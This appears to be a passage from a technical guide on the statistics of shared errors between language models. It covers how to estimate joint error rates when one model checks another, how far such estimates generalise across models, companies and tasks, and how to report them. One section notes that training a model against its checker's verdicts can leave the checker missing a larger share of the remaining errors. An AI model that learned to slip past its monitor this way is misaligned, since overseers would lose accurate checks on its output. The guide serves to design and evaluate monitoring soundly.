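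When all pairs have a true correlation of 0.3, sampling error explains nearly all the variation in the estimates, so $w$ is close to zero and every estimate moves back to about 0.3. In Kohli's data, the 36 estimates have a standard deviation of 0.111, while the standard error with 1,000 items is about 0.03. This makes $w$ about 0.92, so most of the spread between those pairs of judges is real. The lowest estimate, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, moves only from 0.161 to 0.18. With 100 items, $w$ would be only a little above one half.

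Often the question is narrower, such as whether B or C would be the better checker for A. Comparing separate intervals for the A–B and A–C correlations wastes information, because all three models attempted the same items. The team should instead resample the items, calculate both correlations from each resample and use the resulting differences to form an interval.

Joint error rates can be compared by counting. Suppose A errs on 100 of 1,000 items. B misses 30 of those and C misses 20, including 12 that both miss. The 12 cancel out, leaving 18 errors that only C would catch and eight that only B would catch. The difference in joint error rate is 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 2.0. Treating the two rates as if they came from separate items would give an interval from −0.4 to 2.4. McNemar's test, which compares two models' accuracy when applied to all items, tests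 this difference when applied only to A's errors. The exact p-value is 0.076, so C looks better, but the team would want more of A's errors before paying extra for it.

Choosing whole panels makes the selection problem worse, since 28 models can form 3,276 trios. Turkmen and colleagues dealt with this by choosing panels on 80% of their items and measuring error on the other 20%. At each step, their method adds the model whose answers give the most new information about the correct answer. On the medical statements, its best panel had five models and an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for picking the most accurate models. The error rate of a rule that penalised models for giving similar answers levelled off at about 17.3%, because its second and third choices were only 66% or 67% accurate.

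## How far a measured correlation carries to other tasks and models

A pair of models passes if the upper limit on its joint error rate, measured on fresh items, is below the budget. That limit accounts only for chance in which items the team drew, so it applies to those two models, with those prompts and settings, on inputs like the test items. The result does not extend to a different task, the next version of either model, or another pair from the same two companies.

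An operator who plans to run exactly that pair on those inputs needs nothing more. But people often want a general rule, such as "models from different companies fail on different inputs", so that they can skip the measurement. Such a rule is a claim about a population of models, so a study has to sample models as well as items to support it.

### Hundreds of pairs from a few dozen models

Thirty-eight models form 703 pairs, which looks like a large sample. But each model belongs to 37 of those pairs, so one unusual model shifts 37 values at once. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, write each pair's value as an overall mean, plus an effect for each of the two models, plus a remainder specific to the pair. With $M$ models, the average over all pairs then has variance

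$$\frac{4\sigma_g^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)/2}$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the model effects and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the remainders. The second term shrinks with the number of pairs, but the first shrinks only with the number of models. In their data, the individual models account for 61% to 85% of the variation in how pairs rank on shared wrong answers. If that share is 70%, the pairs are worth far fewer independent observations than their number suggests:

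| Models | Pairs | Equivalent independent pairs | Correct standard error as a multiple of the naive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 190 | 14 | 3.7 |
| 38 | 703 | 27 | 5.1 |
| 71 | 2,485 | 50 | 7.0 |
| 349 | 60,726 | 249 | 16 |

Kohli's interval for the nine judges, obtained by resampling items, corresponds to a mean phi of about 0.36 to 0.42. If those judges were a random sample of models, and the 70% share applied to them, the interval would be about 0.30 to 0.48. With the same spread between pairs, it would take about 27 models to estimate the mean phi of a population of models to within 0.05, and more than 160 to estimate it to within 0.02.

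Even if the mean correlation is known exactly, the correlation for a new pair of models can't be predicted closely. If phi averages 0.30 across pairs with a standard deviation of 0.11, most pairs lie between about 0.08 and 0.52. Adding models to the study doesn't narrow that range.

### Resampling the models

The bootstrap that Tieman and Markou use has the model as its unit:

1. Draw $M$ models from the $M$ available, with replacement.
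2. List every pair of draws and look up the value already measured for those two models. A model drawn twice brings in all of its pairs twice. Skip any pair that matches a model with itself.
3. Recalculate the whole statistic from these pairs, including any adjustment for accuracy.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

They checked the method on 300 simulated datasets with no true association. The interval wrongly excluded zero in 3% of them, within the permitted 5%.

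This procedure holds the items fixed. A study that wants to generalise to other items as well as other models should also redraw the items in each round and recalculate every pair's value from them. With fewer than about 20 models, the interval is probably too narrow, as Anglin found for groups of texts.

Models from one company aren't independent draws either. If five models in the pool are fine-tuned versions of Llama, drawing models one at a time counts them as five separate pieces of evidence. It is safer to draw whole companies or base models, though this leaves fewer units (the 38 models came from 20 providers). Similarly, when Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs within and across families, they shuffled the family labels between models rather than between pairs, so relabeling a model affected every pair containing it.

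Researchers test the models that are popular, cheap or available. If those models are unrepresentative, no resampling scheme can correct for the ones left out.

### Different companies

The survey by Kim and colleagues is the broadest evidence on whether using models from different companies reduces shared errors. It covers 349 models on 12,032 questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on HuggingFace, where chance would give 12.7%. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

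They then used regression to estimate how this agreement varies with features of the pair. Two models of average accuracy from different companies would still agree on about 60% of their shared errors on Helm. On HuggingFace, where the regression also covers architecture, the figure is about 40% for models that share neither. The estimated differences, in percentage points, are:

| Change in the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
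|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On Helm, then, how often two models' errors match depends much less on whether they come from the same company than on how accurate they are. An operator who replaces a mediocre checker with an excellent one from another company may reduce the total number of errors but increase the share that match.

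The regressions treat the pairs as independent observations, so their standard errors are too small. Using the published standard error, the same-company effect on Helm is 4.8 standard errors above zero. It would no longer be significant if the correct standard error were 2.5 times as large. The main accuracy effects are more than 40 standard errors from zero and would remain significant even if their standard errors were ten times as large.

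One pair of models on Helm is a good reason not to rely on company names at all when judging whether models share errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Someone who used both for diversity would have gained almost none on these questions.

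Goel and colleagues found a similar effect of capability with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Question difficulty didn't explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. The trend was steeper among models tuned to follow instructions.

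There are reasons to give this rise slightly less weight. CAPA gives a low-confidence model a low score even when it is compared with a copy of itself, so part of the rise could come from models becoming more confident. However, Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures, and the measure that Kim and colleagues use ignores confidence. Wrong answer keys are harder to dismiss as an explanation, because they make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors. Much stronger models have also since replaced those in both surveys.

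Newer studies still find that models from different companies share many errors. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, reports that when Claude Opus 4.7 does badly on an experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually does too. It concludes that switching model families alone is unlikely to close the gap between models and people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

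If the errors behind the forecasting figure are each the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome scored 0 or 1, every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. A correlation of 0.8 between such errors therefore isn't comparable with a phi of 0.8 on right/wrong records.

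### Different families and architectures

The lower error correlation that Gorbett and colleagues found across families partly reflects which models they tested. Two of their five families contained a single model each, so these models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Among the other three families, the correlation fell from 0.36 within a family to 0.30 across families with one type of probe, and from 0.42 to 0.38 with the other. When they also matched the models on size, neither difference was significant, but only 72 comparisons remained, so this isn't evidence that the difference is zero.

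For someone choosing a checker, the spread between pairs matters more than the average effect of changing model family. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, while changing family moved the average by about one percentage point at most.

Fewer studies have examined architecture. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon models, a standard transformer and one built on Mamba, an alternative architecture. Among instruction-tuned models, the transformer had a CAPA of 0.17 with Llama and 0.16 with Mistral, while the Mamba version had 0.07 and 0.06. They conclude that a new architecture may not be enough to increase diversity, partly because the two Falcon models were still fairly similar to each other (0.11), so the developer's data and tuning still have an effect. But the Mamba version's CAPA with Llama and Mistral was less than half the transformer's,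 which seems worth following up, even though one pair of Falcon models can't separate the effect of architecture from other differences in training.

### Low correlation on another benchmark

Looking up a pair's error correlation on a public benchmark is a shortcut that assumes the correlation also holds for the operator's task. Tieman and Markou tested whether an even more convenient measure, the differences between two models' answers to unrelated prompts, predicts shared errors on tests.

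They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. To compare two responses $x$ and $y$, they used a compression program. Such programs exploit repeated patterns, so two responses with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. With $C$ for compressed length, the distance is

$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

If each response compresses to 1,000 bytes alone and the two compress to 1,700 together, the distance is 0.70. They also calculated the distance after randomly shuffling the bytes in each response, and kept only the part of the real distance that the shuffled distance couldn't predict. This removes the effect of length and how often each character appears.

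The models then answered questions from ten benchmark families. Each model answered each question five times, which gives up to 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. The outcome was how often the two models gave the same wrong answer, among pairs with at least one wrong answer, corrected for chance.

Pairs of models whose responses differed more shared fewer wrong answers. After adjustment for accuracy and for differences in meaning, the rank correlation between response difference and shared errors averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) and was negative on all ten benchmarks. So something about a pair carries over from ordinary prose to exam questions, but the effect is small. Given two otherwise similar pairs, picking the one whose responses differ more would find the pair with fewer shared errors about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

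The size of the correlation also depends on the adjustments. With a stronger program for measuring differences in meaning, it shrank to −0.106. With a simpler adjustment for accuracy and none for meaning, it was −0.077, with an interval that included zero. A version of the measure that removes each model's typical level gave a stronger correlation, −0.257, which hardly changed with the stronger program.

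The gains from varied responses were also modest for voting panels. Of the 501,942 possible five-model panels, the 200 with the most varied responses gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority voting, compared with 12.7 for panels of similar accuracy.

How well shared errors transfer seems to depend on the kind of mistake the task tends to produce. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes filters that learn to recognise one model's invalid outputs. For summaries that had to leave out people's names, filters learned from one model worked well on others, because every model made the same mistake, leaking names. For molecules and for MLIR, a format used inside compilers, the filters mostly didn't transfer. Two models could therefore share errors on one part of an operator's work but not on another.

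The average correlation over a whole pool of models varies less between tasks. Kohli's nine judges had a mean phi between 0.33 and 0.44 on four datasets, and Chen found 0.46 for 15 models on a mix of easier tasks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro (grading faults may have affected either figure). Identifying which particular errors are shared is harder. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that two models both accept. It ranked a shared error above a true claim 82% of the time on familiar datasets and about 65% of the time on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

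### When the task mix, format or version changes

A pair's correlation can change even if neither model does. Suppose customer queries come in two types. On routine questions, each model is wrong 5% of the time, and on questions about new products 30% of the time. Within each type, the errors are independent:

| Share of new-product questions | Error rate of each model | Joint error rate | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
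| 5% | 6.3% | 0.7% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.0% | 0.11 |
| 40% | 15% | 3.8% | 0.12 |

A pair whose joint error rate is exactly at the 2% budget goes well over it after a product launch, while phi barely changes. The team can prepare by reporting the joint error rate for each type of query. When the mix of queries changes, the team multiplies each rate by that type's new share and adds the results. This works only for types already in the test, and only if the questions within each type stay similar.

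A low joint error rate may also not hold under a different cutoff for counting an answer as "yes". Gorbett and colleagues asked models whether claims were true and found that pairs jointly accepted 30.2% of false ones. Many of the models leaned towards "yes". When the researchers adjusted the cutoff so that each model's rate of "yes" answers matched that of a probe of its internal activations, the figure was 13.3% for the same models and claims.

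Multiple-choice tests can also produce shared errors that disappear in free text, as when two models both default to "A" when unsure. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and when Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter. The pattern also depended on a single model, Llama-3.2-1B, so pool-wide analyses are worth repeating with each model left out in turn.

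Model updates also limit how far a measured correlation carries. By the time Tieman and Markou ran a follow-up comparison, eight of their 38 models were no longer available. A new version may behave almost exactly like the old one, but nobody can tell from the version number whether it does. On Helm, two Llama models from successive releases agreed on 97% of their shared errors.

Retesting takes fairly little work if the team keeps its graded items. Suppose A's new version misses 80 of the 1,000 stored items, including 60 that the old version also missed. The team already has B's results for those 60, so it needs 1,000 runs of A and only 20 of B (more if it wants repeated runs).

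Updating a model can also increase the share of its errors that a checker misses, even if the checker stays the same. Suppose model A makes 100 errors and checker B misses 30 of them. If A's developers train it against B's verdicts and remove half of the 70 errors that B caught, 65 remain, and B misses 30 of those, or 46%. The joint error rate hasn't changed, but multiplying A's new error rate by B's old miss rate of 30% would underestimate it.

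### Testing a checker on its partner's errors

Most measurements so far have two models answer the same question separately. A checker instead receives A's answer, and often A's reasoning, as input. Its error rate when checking can be higher or lower than when it works alone.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models' accuracy when the conversation contained earlier mistakes was not strongly correlated with their accuracy when it didn't. Models that were confident in a correct answer could still go wrong after seeing a bad one. So B may accept A's wrong solution to an item that B solves correctly by itself. B may also catch a wrong solution to an item it couldn't have solved, since some wrong solutions are easy to spot.

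A checker's miss rate also depends on which model made the errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without showing them the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family that gets 41% right on the multiple-choice version. It accepted 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which gets 51% right. If those accuracies carry over to free text, Qwen2.5-72B accepted at least half of the smaller Qwen model's wrong answers (30 of every 59) but possibly only a third of Llama's (16 of every 49). In that case, a miss rate measured on Llama's errors would be much too low for the smaller Qwen model's.

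The pattern extended beyond related models. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, and recommend calibrating every combination of model and judge against known answers.

The test should therefore give B A's actual wrong answers, in the format the system will use. Errors planted in correct answers are a poor substitute because they may look nothing like A's. The test also needs a sample of A's correct answers, because a useless checker that rejects everything would still catch every error.

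### What a report should state

A claim that two or more models fail separately is hard to judge without the following details. The right-hand column applies the list to Tieman and Markou, who claim that models whose responses differ more share fewer wrong answers.

| What to state | Tieman and Markou |
|---|---|
| The claim, its statistic and any margin set in advance | An association across pairs, with no pair tested against a margin |
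| Exact models, settings and how they entered the study | 38 models from 20 providers, under a fixed sampling policy |
| Items, how many, and how close they are to real use | Ten families of tests with fixed answers; tool use left to future work |
| Runs per item | Five |
| Error rates and shared errors, with the baseline for chance | Same wrong answers, with chance estimated from the other 36 models |
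| How the study graded and checked joint failures | Automatic grading against each benchmark's reference answers |
| What the interval resamples | Models within each benchmark; variation between benchmarks for the average |
| How the study chose its best pairs or panels | From open-ended responses alone, without the test answers |

The design handles repeated runs and selection well. It chooses panels without looking at the test answers, so it avoids picking a panel whose measured correlation is the lowest of many partly by chance.

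The baseline is more debatable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that "excess" agreement always depends on the null model and on which models and items are in the study. Here, replacing some of the other 36 models could change a pair's score even if the pair's answers stayed the same. The grading also relies on the benchmarks' answer keys, and two of the ten benchmarks, GSM8K and GPQA, contain questions with doubtful or invalid keys.

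The interval from −0.309 to −0.122 reflects how much the result varies between ten benchmarks, but all ten used the same 38 models. If those models are an unusual set, all ten results could be off in the same direction, and the spread between benchmarks wouldn't show it. The intervals for single benchmarks do resample models, but only four of the ten exclude zero. An operator could reasonably use the measure to shortlist pairs, but would then have to test the shortlisted pair on graded items from its own task.
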